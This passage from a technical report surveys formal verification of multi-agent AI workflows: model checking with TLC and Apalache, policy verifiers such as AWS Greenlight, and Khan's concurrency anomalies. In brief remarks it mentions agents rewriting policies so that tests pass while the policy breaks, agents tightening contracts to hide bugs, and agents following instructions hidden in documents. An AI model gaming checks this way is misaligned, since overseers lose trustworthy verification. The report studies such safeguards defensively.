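Agentproof's seven forms can't express this rule directly, because the language has no past-time operators and no way to write "not paying, until approval". The optional human-step check is the right one to use. The order is easy to reverse, as the paper's own "Deploy approval" example shows. Xavier and colleagues trace this rule to controls on software changes, but its formula requires the approval to come *after* the deployment. The requirement is also weaker than the usual meaning of $\mathbf{F}$, because in the paper's automaton a violation occurs only if a second deployment comes before the approval. A run that deploys once and never gets an approval ends in the "waiting" state and passes.

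Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves to include typical patterns and known mistakes. The tool found structural defects in five: two dead ends, one unreachable exit, one router with unconditional edges and one tool node without a tool. It flagged ten for having no human step. The reported precision for that check is 0.75, with one false positive, but this excludes findings classed as arguable, so only three of the ten appear to be clear faults. Because the defects were planted, these results measure detection and can't be used to estimate how common such defects are.

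They also wrote 15 ordering rules and compared the graph search with 180 random runs. The search found every violation of the forbidden-event and response rules that occurred in the runs. It also found a missing email review that the runs had not exposed. All 15 rules fit the seven forms, but this is weak evidence that the forms suffice, because the same people designed both.

The checks run quickly. On synthetic graphs, the structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds for 50 nodes and about 105 milliseconds for 5,000. The search over pairs covered at most 24 pairs on any of the 18 workflows. The larger benefit is less work for the developer. A hand-written model of the eight-node email workflow for SPIN, an established model checker, takes about 60 lines, and the developer has to update it whenever the workflow changes.

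These checks are meaningful only if the extraction is correct. On 27 small test programs that imitate the four frameworks, the tool recovered every node and edge. But in LangGraph, it identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would classify a step called `manager_approval` as a model call and raise a false alarm. Worse, it could classify a model call named `humanize_reply` as a human step, which could hide a missing approval.

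A more serious gap is that the method can miss violations when agents act at the same time. The paper defines a run as a single path through the graph, so at a parallel fork a run follows only one branch. Suppose two parallel branches each draft an email and then have it reviewed, and a rule requires a review between one draft and the next. In a real run, both drafts can come before either review, which breaks the rule, but every path through the graph contains only one draft. Xavier and colleagues' argument that their search misses no violations therefore holds only for workflows that run one node at a time. The method also can't check for the budget race, because the graph has no variable for the amount spent.

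### Rules about a single request

Checking a rule about a single request doesn't require a search over runs, but there can be infinitely many possible requests. A logical solver handles this by looking for a contradiction instead of trying each request in turn. To check that a policy rejects every unapproved request, for example, an engineer gives the solver the opposite claim, that the policy accepts some unapproved request. The solver then either finds such a request or proves that none exists.

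Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) applies this to the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions on requests. Kubernetes, for example, can use CEL expressions to decide whether to admit a change to a cluster. Google released the verifier in August 2026, largely because agents now write and rewrite such policies, and an agent can make a policy pass the existing tests while breaking it in cases they don't cover. The verifier translates a CEL expression into logic for the Z3 solver and supports three kinds of claim.

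The simplest property is that an expression is true for all inputs. Google's example is a rule that every port number is above 1024 or at most 80, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample.

Another property to check is that two expressions always give the same answer. For example, an agent might shorten "(production and port 80) or (production and port 443)" to "production and port 80 or port 443". Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the new version also allows port 443 outside production, and the verifier returns that case as a counterexample.

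The most general claim has the form "if these assumptions hold, so does this conclusion". In Google's example, the assumptions are that a request has no approval and its sender is not an administrator, and the conclusion is that the policy refuses it. The verifier finds a privileged request to production that the policy allows, because an earlier line admits such requests without requiring approval.

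Google claims that "Verified" covers every possible input and that every "Violated" is a real, reproducible bug. When a possible fault depends on a custom function it can't interpret, the verifier returns "Inconclusive" instead of reporting what might be a false alarm. Developers can limit how deeply the verifier examines nested data, and a proof then presumably holds only up to that limit. Each result concerns one evaluation of one policy, so it doesn't establish that every tool call passes through the policy or that a sequence of individually acceptable requests is harmless.

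### Who chooses the checker

In most published work, a person chooses how to check each property. Amazon's engineers chose TLA+ for their protocols, and a developer using the CEL verifier picks one of the three kinds of claim. Within a tool, the choice often follows a fixed table. Agentproof, for instance, compiles each rule form into a particular automaton. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, uses Cedar, which automated reasoning can analyse, for agent rules about a single request, and a separate language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on earlier actions.

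Language models now make some of these choices for program code. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, which runs code checkers such as CBMC on programs that come without specifications, including an operating system and a compiler written largely by language models. CBMC searches a program's executions up to a bound, but someone has to supply the properties and the bound and decide how much surrounding code to include. In BMC-Agent, language-model agents make these decisions.

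One agent writes a contract for each function, stating what the function requires from its callers and what it guarantees. Another reads the code and selects optional checks, such as integer overflow, because turning on every check everywhere would hide real faults among irrelevant warnings. It also sets the loop bounds and the time limit, and chooses which called functions CBMC should analyse in full and which it should replace with their contracts.

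Sun and colleagues illustrate the process with a function that reads four bytes from memory. The agent first proposes a contract requiring that the address not be null. CBMC returns a counterexample in which the address is valid but fewer than four bytes are readable. Every caller inside the program supplies four bytes, so the agent tightens the contract to require them, and CBMC then proves the function safe. An agent could hide any bug by tightening a contract far enough, so BMC-Agent has the solver test whether an observed caller could break the new condition. In a run on 600 functions of the operating system, the tool rejected 95 tightenings in 611 rounds of refinement.

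Agents are meant to propose and solvers to verify, but solvers don't verify everything. At the end, a language model judges whether a counterexample could arise in the deployed system, and no solver tests whether the agent turned on enough checks. If the agent leaves out the check for integer overflow, a result with no errors doesn't rule out overflow. BMC-Agent catches only the extreme case where no conditions were checked, and treats that success as inconclusive.

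On the operating system, BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs, and manual review confirmed 21. The run took about 85 seconds and cost an estimated 15 cents per function. To measure how much the agents' choices helped, Sun and colleagues replaced them with a fixed configuration on 47 functions containing 11 of the confirmed bugs. The fixed configuration found only two of the 11. The comparison favors the full system, because that system had already found all 11 bugs and any new bugs found by the fixed configuration would not have counted.

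A public benchmark provides better evidence. On 29 Linux driver programs with a known reachable error, CBMC alone reached the error in 10, and BMC-Agent, using the same CBMC, reached it in 18. On a set of smaller programs that CBMC already handled well, the two scored the same. Linux maintainers have also merged 14 of 42 proposed fixes.

The 21 bugs in the operating system are arithmetic errors, memory errors and one badly checked packet length. All of them show up when one function runs by itself, and none is a race. According to UA.News' *Amazon's AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*, AWS says that its Project Code Confidence, which also pairs language models with automated reasoning, did find race conditions, among more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects.

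### The step from English to formulas

Language models can get the meaning of a requirement wrong when they write it as a formula, just as they can with a specification. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects verdicts on whether a given plan is valid. They used a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems in which each action has conditions and effects.

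GPT-4o and GPT-5 each received one worked example and translated every plan into a model for NuSMV. Facts became true-or-false variables, and the conditions of each action became guards. A variable called *stage* kept the actions in the order of the plan. The goal became a formula of the form $\mathbf{F}(goal)$, and NuSMV checked whether it held. For comparison, the same language models judged the plans without any formal step.

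| Model and method | Accuracy | F1 score | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, through NuSMV | 52.06% | 51.48% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 80.37% | 79.95% | 0% |
| GPT-5, through NuSMV | 95.89% | 96.30% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 99.59% | 99.65% | 0% |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of accepted plans that were valid) with recall (the share of valid plans that were accepted). Accuracy and F1 exclude plans that got no usable verdict, usually because the generated model had a syntax error. If those plans count as wrong, accuracy with NuSMV falls to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o.

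The formal method was less accurate than direct judgement for both models, and with GPT-5 it took three times as long. NuSMV is deterministic, so the extra errors most likely came from the translation. With GPT-5, they were mostly good plans being rejected, as shown by precision of 99.44% and recall of 93.34%. Ramani and colleagues also found cases in which the formal model GPT-5 wrote passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent, and these can count as correct in the table.

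These results don't mean that direct judgement is the better method for concurrent agents, because the *stage* variable allows only one order of actions. NuSMV had a single run to examine, and a simple simulation would have done as well. The experiment therefore tests translation, but not the model checker's ability to search many possible orders. Both language models are also old, and newer ones may translate more reliably. A person can at least inspect a formula, but people also get these translations wrong, as Agentproof's deployment rule shows.

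### What AWS Greenlight claims to prove

AWS Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, depends on the same translation. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls, and the service turns those rules into logic. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight then does two separate jobs. Before deployment, it uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules and find paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. After people approve the rules, an enforcement point outside the agent checks each tool call and blocks any that break a rule. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the analysis covers combinations of access that together allow an unintended action.

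In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman says the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. Shawn Bice, the vice president responsible for the service, makes a narrower claim in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. Greenlight searches the possible combinations of tool calls and returns a counterexample if one breaks a rule. If none does, the result is a proof, but only for the rules and system that the customer has specified and modelled.

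Bice's version is the defensible one, because a misinterpretation can enter when the language model drafts the rule, before any proof begins. His example is an airline rule that the agent must never leave a passenger stranded. To check this rule, someone has to restate it in terms of tool calls, perhaps as "never cancel a booking before confirming its replacement". Even if the agent is proven to follow the restated rule, a passenger can still be stranded if the airline later cancels the replacement flight.

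Greenlight's proof also doesn't yet extend to interactions between agents, since AWS has only announced plans to support multi-agent systems.

Some requirements can't be checked this way. Whether a tool call matches the user's request is hard to express as a formula, and Google uses a language model to judge it. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes how the model compares each proposed call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. It can stop an agent that follows instructions hidden in a document, but Google warns that its verdicts may vary and recommends using it alongside other controls.

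Rules about history are easier to formalise, and AWS enforces them while the agent runs. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that the gateway permits only if a matching approval came within the past hour. This is the formula $\mathbf{G}(pay \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\;approve)$ with a time limit and a check that both events concern the same shares. Dogwood can also keep a running total under a threshold, but this may not stop the two purchasing agents from overspending. The history records a response only once the action completes, so if the total sums completed payments and both agents send their requests before either payment finishes, both requests can pass. The history also covers only one session, so two agents in separate sessions would each get a budget of 10.

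## Searching every interleaving state by state

The most direct way to check an invariant is to visit every reachable state and test the invariant in each. TLC works this way, and the method fits in a few lines:

```
check(initial_states, successors, invariant):
    parent = empty map       # also records which states are known
    queue  = empty queue     # known states still to expand

    for each s in initial_states:
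        parent[s] = none
        if invariant fails in s: return path_to(s)
        add s to the back of queue

    while queue is not empty:
        s = remove the state at the front of queue
        for each t in successors(s):
            if t is not in parent:
                parent[t] = s
                if invariant fails in t: return path_to(t)
                add t to the back of queue

    return "the invariant holds in every reachable state"

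path_to(t):
    follow parent from t back to an initial state
    return those states in reverse order
```

The `successors` function encodes the specification. It returns every state that some action can produce from `s`, including one for each option when a language model has a free choice.

The `parent` map records which states the search has already reached and the state from which it first reached each one. Following these links back from a violation rebuilds the counterexample. *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, in the TLA+ documentation, explains both uses while building a similar checker.

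Each state enters the search queue at most once, so the search ends whenever there are finitely many reachable states, even if the agents can loop forever. TLC enforces a bound, such as a maximum length for a queue in the model, by testing any state that exceeds it but not adding that state to the search queue.

The queue also makes the search breadth-first, so it expands every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, and so on. The first path found to any state is therefore a shortest one, and the first violation found has a shortest possible trace. With several threads, however, one thread can run ahead of the others and report a longer trace.

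Because the search stops at the first violation, one broken invariant can hide another. Zheng and Zhang therefore run TLC separately for each of their 11 security principles, which gives them a counterexample for every principle that fails.

### The search on the shared budget

With two agents, a price of 6 and a limit of 10, the search finds these states:

| Steps taken | New states | Situation |
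|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Neither agent has moved |
| 1 | 2 | One agent has checked |
| 2 | 3 | Both have checked, or one has checked and paid |
| 3 | 4 | One has paid, and the other's check has passed or failed |
| 4 | 3 | Both are done, with *spent* at 12, or at 6 with either A or B as the buyer |

That makes 13 states. If the checker always tries A's step before B's, the overspend is the twelfth state it finds. The parent links lead from there back through "A has paid", "both have checked" and "A has checked" to the start. This path is the counterexample from the beginning of the report.

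The six possible orders contain 24 steps in total, but the search follows at most 14 transitions. Once both agents have checked, it no longer matters who checked first, so the two paths share everything that follows. This merging matters more as agents are added:

| Agents | Orders of steps | Reachable states | States if agents are interchangeable | States if check and payment are one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
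| 2 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 90 | 69 | 19 | 13 |
| 5 | 113,400 | 2,133 | 76 | 81 |
| 10 | about 2.4 quadrillion | 8,718,073 | 726 | 5,121 |

The third column equals $2^n + 5^n - 4^n$ for $n$ agents. Each agent is in one of five conditions: not yet checked, passed but not yet paid, failed but not yet finished, paid, or finished without paying. Before the first payment, only the first two are possible, which gives $2^n$ states. After that, every combination with at least one paid agent is reachable, which adds $5^n - 4^n$.

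The last column describes a different system, in which nothing can happen between an agent's check and its payment. With two agents, its five states are the start, two states in which one agent has finished, and two final states that differ in which agent bought the item. *Spent* never exceeds 6, so all five are safe.

### Storing the states

A large search often runs out of memory before time, because the checker has to remember every state it has visited. Udupa, Desai and Rajamani (2016) say in *Depth Bounded Explicit State Model Checking* that checkers that list states individually tend to use depth-first search because breadth-first search needs so much memory. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before backing up, so it doesn't need a long queue. However, the first counterexample it finds may be much longer than necessary.

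A depth limit also becomes harder to apply. Suppose a depth-first search first reaches a state by a long path, with one step left before the limit. If it later reaches the same state by a short path, it will turn back because it has already visited it, and it may miss a violation three steps further on. Udupa and colleagues give algorithms that avoid this and find every violation reachable within the limit.

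TLC searches breadth-first and stores its data on disk, using main memory as a cache. Yu and colleagues explain that it also saves space by storing only a 64-bit fingerprint of each visited state, computed from the state's contents. The queue of states to explore still holds full states, because TLC needs them to compute successors. After finding a violation, TLC has only a chain of fingerprints, so it reruns the specification along that chain to recover the states.

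Two different states can have the same fingerprint. TLC would then treat the second as already visited and never test or expand it. Such a collision can hide a violation but can't create a false one, because TLC evaluates the invariant on the full state. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance of any collision among $N$ states is about $N^2/2^{65}$. Felipe (2025) called the risk irrelevant in a reply to a TLA+ mailing list user whose run had ended with a notice about this probability.

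That is right for most runs, but the risk of a collision grows with the square of the number of states. It is about 1 in 420,000 for 9.3 million states and about 1 in 37 for a billion. A collision affects the result only if the lost state violated the invariant or was the only route to a violation. With the shorter 32-bit hashes that the TLA+ documentation suggests trying as an exercise, about 77,000 states would give an even chance of a collision.

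### Skipping redundant states

Symmetry reduction works because agents are often interchangeable. The state in which A has paid and B hasn't moved has the same possible futures as the state with the names swapped, so the checker can keep only one of the two. This reduces the 13 budget states to 8, and the 8.7 million states for ten agents to 726.

Symmetry reduction is valid only if swapping the agents' names leaves the initial states, the actions and the invariant unchanged. If only agent A may exceed a limit, for example, the agents aren't interchangeable, and a checker that treats them as if they were can miss a real violation.

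Partial-order reduction skips orders that differ only in the sequence of independent steps. Two steps are independent if they lead to the same state in either order and neither enables nor prevents the other. A's check and B's payment aren't independent, because the payment changes what the check finds. That conflict causes the overspend, so the checker has to explore both orders.

By contrast, the purchasing decision in the 27-state version changes only the agent's own position, so it can't interfere with the other agent's actions. The checker can let A decide first and then B, and skip every order in which one agent checks or pays while the other is still undecided. This leaves 21 states, including the overspend. The checker can't miss a violation by skipping those orders, because a decision never changes *spent*.

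### Four anomalies in shared memory

Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* uses TLC to find what can go wrong when agents share memory and tools. Each operation consists of a read, a generation phase, and a write. For each one, a log records the memory cells the agent read and wrote, their values, the times of the read and write, the tool the agent planned to use, and the tools available at the start and end. The length of the log serves as the clock.

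Khan defines four anomalies as TLA+ formulas over this log:

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent writes on the basis of a value that another agent has since changed | Agent 2 reads an empty cell, agent 1 fills it, and agent 2 then commits as if it were empty |
| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before it commits | An agent picks one of two tools, the system removes it, and the agent commits the call anyway |
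| Causal cascade | The system cancels an operation, but another operation that used its result survives | One operation writes a value, a second reads it and commits, and the system then cancels the first |
| Tool-effect reordering | Actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended | An agent issues two writes, and the runtime commits the second one first |

The formal definition of stale generation requires operations $i$ and $j$ by different agents, and a cell $c$ that $i$ reads and $j$ writes, such that

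$$read\_time_i < write\_time_j < write\_time_i$$

and the value $i$ read in $c$ differs from the value $j$ wrote there. The budget race fits this pattern: A reads *spent* as 0, B raises it to 6, and A then pays. At a price of 5, the same order still counts as stale generation although the agents stay within the budget. The anomaly therefore signals a risk, and the agents may still do no harm.

Of the four counterexamples that TLC found, the one for reordering needs only one agent, because the runtime can reorder a single agent's actions.

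An earlier definition of causal cascade looked for any value that an agent had read but no logged operation had written. That also caught harmless reads of initial values in runs where the system had cancelled nothing. The new definition checks directly whether a surviving operation depends on a cancelled one. When checked with TLC, it ignored the harmless case and still caught the cascade.

The search also showed that stale generation can occur even if every agent reads a correct snapshot of memory when it starts. TLC found a counterexample after exploring only 1,934 states, in which the snapshot was correct when the agent read it but out of date by the time the agent wrote. To prevent this, the values the agent read must also stay unchanged until it commits.

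Finding a violation took far less searching than showing that none existed. In a model of CodeCRDT, a system in which agents write code in parallel, the model checker TLC found stale generation after searching 2,997 to 6,126 states. The largest search that finished covered 9,348,770 states, with two agents, one cell and three operations, and took 38 seconds. With three agents and six operations, TLC searched more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

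### From formulas to running code

The TLA+ formulas describe faulty logs, but an operator needs a program that can recognise them. Khan wrote a Rust detector for each anomaly and checked the detectors with Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. The proofs establish that every detector except the one for causal cascades reports an anomaly exactly when its formula is true. The causal-cascade detector uses the earlier, broader definition because an ordinary log doesn't record which operations the system cancelled. It can therefore raise false alarms.

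Khan also built three versions of the shared memory meant to prevent stale generation. In the first, an agent locks the cells it needs before reading and holds the locks until it has written. The second uses no locks, but rejects an operation at commit time if anything the agent read is no longer current. The third works like the second but skips the check for operations that write nothing.

The proofs show that the first two always prevent stale generation. The third prevents it only if every operation writes something. Its check misses an agent that reads an old ticket and passes its conclusion on in a message without writing to memory, which happened in 3% of test sessions on one workload.

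Khan proved these results for abstract state machines, and then needed to show that the Rust code follows them. A refinement proof does this one step at a time. It defines a function $\alpha$ that turns each state $c$ of the program into a state of the abstract machine, and shows that

$$concrete\_step(c, c') \implies abstract\_step(\alpha(c), \alpha(c')).$$

If the initial states also correspond, every run of the program matches a run of the abstract machine, so the program has the same safety property.

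The proofs treat each operation's start and commit as indivisible and rely on Rust's standard lock to make them so. Khan tested the locking scheme separately with GenMC, a checker for multithreaded programs. GenMC covered 2, 6 and 24 executions for two, three and four agents, respectively, and found no lost update. Those counts match the number of orders in which the agents can take the lock, so GenMC didn't need to explore every interleaving of the smaller steps. The check doesn't prove that the standard library's lock works correctly, which the paper lists among its remaining assumptions.

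Verified designs also exist for preventing the other three anomalies, but they have been tested less with real agents. The design for causal cascades tracks which operations depend on which, so that cancelling one also cancels its dependents. Khan replayed 600 sessions from three language models through this design. In 120 of them, a supervising agent withdrew a plan. Work based on the withdrawn plan survived in all 120 without the safeguard and in none with it. Khan points out that the absence of surviving work follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the design runs on real agents' output.

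### What the determinism assumption affects

Khan's model assumes that a language model's output depends only on the values it read and the tools it could see. In practice, the same input can produce different outputs, but the search and the proofs don't rely on the assumption. The TLA+ specification leaves the written value as a free choice, so TLC covers every value within its bounds.

Because of this assumption, an alarm shows that an agent read a value that later changed, but it can't show that the agent would have acted differently with the new value.

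To test whether an alarm had affected a decision, Khan compared the decisions agents made with the old value and with the new one. A reviewer changed its verdict in all 43 cases, an engineer in 18 of 33, and an editor in none of 100. On the document-editing workload, only 43 of 143 alarms, about 30%, had affected a decision. Khan used a language model to check whether the free-text decisions differed, and a person who reviewed 60 of its results agreed with 59.

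In all these cases the old value was an empty cell, so it is hardly surprising that a reviewer's verdict changed once there was a document to review. In a separate test with two non-empty values, the agent changed its decision in 150 of 200 cases, mostly when the values fell on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

### Faults in released software

The clearest reordering fault is in LangGraph's ToolNode, the component that runs the tool calls a language model requests. When a model requests several calls at once, ToolNode starts them together, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan gave models a task with five dependent steps: create a database, update its structure, load data, build a search index, and open it to live traffic. The prompt didn't ask for parallel calls.

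GPT-4o-mini requested several calls at once in all 30 runs, and the calls took effect out of order in 22. Llama 3.2 requested several calls at once in 3 of 30 runs, with 2 reorderings. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call at a time in all 60 runs and never triggered the fault. In some of the runs with reordered calls, the system opened live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet.

The conversation record lists the results in the requested order even when the calls took effect in a different order, so a developer reading it wouldn't see the problem. Running the calls one after another removed every reordering, but each call had to wait for the previous one to finish.

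The calls and the LangGraph component were real, but Khan simulated the tools and their delays. When the delays were equal, nothing came out of order. The experiment therefore shows that the fault exists and how it works, but the 22 in 30 figure doesn't measure how often it occurs in deployed systems.

The second case comes from deer-flow, ByteDance's open-source agent application. Users could see a to-do list while the agent worked, but the list vanished when the run finished. A later step had sent an update with an empty to-do field, and LangGraph keeps only the last write by default. Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items. Both survived once the code used deer-flow's own merge function, which combines updates instead of overwriting the list. Khan also proved in Verus that no contribution is ever lost in a simple model of such a channel, where updates only add to the list.

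In deer-flow, the merge function conflicts with another component, which declares the same field with an incompatible type. Removing the function to resolve that conflict brings back the data loss.

This loss doesn't need an unusual interleaving, though Khan presents it as a concurrency fault. The later step always runs after the list exists, so an ordinary test can catch the loss, and deer-flow's own regression test does. Letta, a system that gives agents lasting memory, provides a better example of concurrent loss. When Khan had four agents add to one shared block at the same time, over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error.

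None of these cases is stale generation, the anomaly that Khan's deployed runtimes prevent. Letta refreshes an agent's view of memory before each generation step, which leaves little time for the view to go out of date, and Khan hasn't found a framework that holds an old view through a long generation. That time may be longer for agents that read the outside world through tools, because their earlier readings stay in the conversation and can go out of date, as in the Kubernetes case at the start of the report.

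### How often, and at what cost

Khan chose the test workloads to cover a range of outcomes. In one, an editor and a reviewer always read the same document before either writes, so stale generation occurred in all 100 sessions. In another, a planner finishes before an executor starts, and stale generation occurred once. In a third, three agents handle a support ticket, and the rate was 35%. These rates show that the detector can distinguish the workloads, and Khan doesn't present them as estimates for real systems.

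Six further scenarios followed public examples for agent frameworks. Stale generation occurred in none of the 500 sessions across the five scenarios without shared memory, and in 90 of the 100 sessions of the one with a shared workspace. Khan concedes that this difference follows largely from the definition.

The detector also found no cases in 600 recorded runs from a public collection of 1,242. Khan's software couldn't convert the formats of the other 642. Few of the converted runs had agents reading and writing the same memory, so the result is weak evidence about systems whose agents do.

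Prevention cost less than Khan expected. Locking raised the cost per session on the support-ticket workload by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made little difference on the other two workloads. The check at commit time had no clear effect on cost when Khan compared separate sets of sessions. In a more sensitive comparison of matched sessions, the check increased token use by about 8% on one workload.

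These figures are too favourable to prevention because both methods discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session of the document workload. Those sessions cost about the same as before but produced less, and a team that needed the review would have to pay for it again.

The paper also describes the commit-time method in this comparison as the full check, but the 97% success rate it reports for that method is from the version that skips read-only operations. Khan says elsewhere that the pilot didn't implement the full check, so the cost figures probably come from the weaker version.

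A later experiment counted repeated work and made sure that prevention succeeded in every session. Over 155 matched sessions with GPT-4o-mini and up to 16 agents, the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the percentage of attempts the system rejected, so rejecting one attempt in ten raises token use by about 11%. Locking added almost no tokens, but agents waited longer, and the estimated delay grew several-fold with 16 agents.

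### A three-agent check in Token Coherence

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) applies the same kind of search to a different problem, the overhead of sending a shared document to every agent whenever it changes. The proposed protocol comes from computer hardware, where processors keep local copies of the same memory. Each agent's copy is modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. Before an agent writes, the protocol marks the other copies invalid, and the agents holding them fetch the new version only when they need it.

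TLC checked the protocol with three agents and one document. Parakhin reports about 2,400 states, no deadlocks, and no violations of three properties: at most one agent holds a modified copy, the version number never falls, and no copy becomes too old.

Parakhin believes the properties hold for ten agents because the specification treats all agents alike, but he says he hasn't verified this and doesn't claim it. He accepts that four or five agents might reveal new problems. Symmetry can make a search smaller, but it doesn't prove that a result for three agents holds for ten. He also hasn't verified that an agent waiting for a document eventually gets it, and the model leaves out the time when an invalidation message is in transit.

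The printed specification also doesn't match the reported results, which is a more basic problem. Its age limit compares an agent's step count with the document's version number, although the two measure different things. The step count starts at 0, the version starts at 1, and the difference may be at most 3. An agent that reads five times in a row reaches a difference of 4, so TLC should report a violation after five steps. Both numbers can also grow without limit, so a search of 2,400 states needs a bound that the printed specification doesn't include.

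The reported counterexample has a similar problem. Parakhin removes the step that invalidates other copies before a write, and says TLC then finds two agents with modified copies. But in the printed specification, the write itself also invalidates every other copy, so the second agent loses its permission to write as soon as the first one writes, and the violation can't occur. TLC presumably checked a different version, so the printed one doesn't support the three properties even for three agents.

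## Searching with logical formulas up to a fixed depth

A checker can also look for a violation by turning the claim "some run of $k$ steps breaks the invariant" into a single logical formula. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true, so the checker doesn't have to visit states one by one.

*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced this method as bounded model checking. Hardware checkers already used formulas to represent large sets of states, but they stored the formulas as binary decision diagrams, a standard form that can outgrow a computer's memory. SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, don't need that form and could already handle thousands of variables.

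For an initial condition $I$, a transition relation $R$ and an invariant $P$, the formula is

$$I(s_0) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} R(s_i, s_{i+1}) \;\land\; \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \neg P(s_i).$$

The first part makes $s_0$ an initial state. The middle part requires a legal transition between each pair of consecutive states up to $s_k$, and the last part requires the invariant to be false in at least one state. A solution gives a value to every variable in every state, so it is a counterexample. If there is no solution, no run violates the invariant within $k$ steps. The checker usually starts with $k = 0$ and raises it by one each time, so the first counterexample it finds is a shortest one.

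The formula requires exactly $k$ transitions, so a run that stops early can't satisfy it. Biere and colleagues therefore require every state to have a successor. TLA+ meets this requirement by allowing steps that change nothing.

### Unrolling the shared budget

In the budget example, a state has five values: the amount spent, and each agent's position and remembered answer. At depth 3 the formula covers four states, so it has 20 unknowns. It has no solution because *spent* takes four steps to pass 10. It must rise by 6 twice, so both agents must pay, and each must check first.

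At depth 4 the formula has 25 unknowns, and the solver returns one of the four orders in which both checks come before either payment. It doesn't need a list of the 13 reachable states.

No run of the budget example has more than four steps that change anything, so at a price of 5, finding no solution at depth 4 would prove the invariant for two agents. In general, searching to the system's diameter is enough. The diameter is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of states. Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute it, and proofs for unlimited depth usually use other methods.

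A solver can also handle a wide range of values without listing them. Suppose the engineer counts the budget in cents and lets *spent* start at any value from 0 to 10 million. TLC would have to generate 10,000,001 initial states, but the formula needs only one variable with a lower and an upper bound.

Biere and colleagues tested their checker on circuits they knew were hard to check with decision diagrams. For a 16-bit multiplier, the best solver verified all 16 output bits in about 18 minutes, while an improved version of the established checker SMV ran out of memory on the ninth bit. They also removed some fairness conditions from a circuit that controls access to a shared resource. The solvers found the resulting fault within a second, even with 15 users, a case that took the improved SMV 24 minutes. For the correct circuit, the solvers could show only that no counterexample of length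 5 or 10 existed.

CBMC, the checker that BMC-Agent runs, later extended the method to programs. The 2018 CAV Award went jointly to the original work and this extension, according to JKU's *Bounded Model Checking* page.

### How Apalache encodes TLA+

A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, but TLA+ specifications contain numbers, sets, records and tables. Apalache uses an SMT solver, which also supports integers and other kinds of data. *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* (Konnov, Kukovec and Tran, 2019) describes how Apalache translates TLA+ into formulas for the solver.

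Apalache first replaces each named definition with its contents. It then splits `Next` into symbolic transitions, each of which gives every variable exactly one new value. The budget module has two, `Check` and `Pay`, and the solver chooses which agent takes the step. Apalache also requires a type for every value. It works out most types, and the engineer supplies the rest, such as the type of an empty set.

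Sets are harder to translate because their contents may depend on earlier choices. Apalache represents each value by a symbol called a cell, and links a set's cell to the cells of everything the set might contain. A true-or-false variable on each link determines whether the item is in the set. For example, to select the payments above 5 from a set of two pending payments with unknown amounts, Apalache creates a new set linked to the same two payments. It then adds the rule that a payment is in the new set exactly when it is in the old one and exceeds 5. The solver can then handle all four possible selections at once. Apalache translates a table such as `ok` into a set of pairs, each containing an agent and its answer.

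Apalache translates `Init` into constraints, then does the same for `Next` once per step. After each step, it uses the solver Z3 to check whether the invariant can be false. Konnov and colleagues prove that the constraints have a solution exactly when the original formula does, so the translation doesn't remove or add violations within the bound.

Otoni proposed in *ADR-011* to represent sets and tables with the solver's built-in arrays instead. Konnov reports in *Tutorial on Apalache* (2024) that this is faster on classical fault-tolerant algorithms.

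### When a solver beats enumeration

Konnov and colleagues ran Apalache and TLC on the same specifications, with minimal changes:

| Specification | Invariant | Apalache | TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting when 12 processes in a ring have finished, with a planted bug | violated | 30 seconds | 9 hours 11 minutes |
| Broadcast among 20 processes that may crash | no violation found | 1 minute 9 seconds, to depth 10 | timed out at depth 2 |
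| Two-phase commit, by which 7 databases all accept or all cancel a transaction | holds | 44 minutes, to depth 10 | 13 seconds, for every reachable state |
| Sharing 3 resources among 5 clients | holds | 2 hours 56 minutes, to depth 7 | 1 minute 49 seconds, for every reachable state |

Apalache works best when there are a huge number of states but a short run exposes the fault. Unlike TLC, it can reason about unbounded integers. *TLA+ Tools* suggests it for specifications with many integer constraints.

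TLC is usually the better choice when the reachable states fit in memory. It stops once it has explored them all, while Apalache has to encode every further step, even if it leads back to states already reached. Konnov and colleagues give an example in which a variable $x$ starts at 0 and each step either changes it to $1 - x$ or leaves it unchanged. TLC stops after finding two states, but an SMT solver often tries all $2^k$ paths at depth $k$, which is more than a million when $k = 20$.

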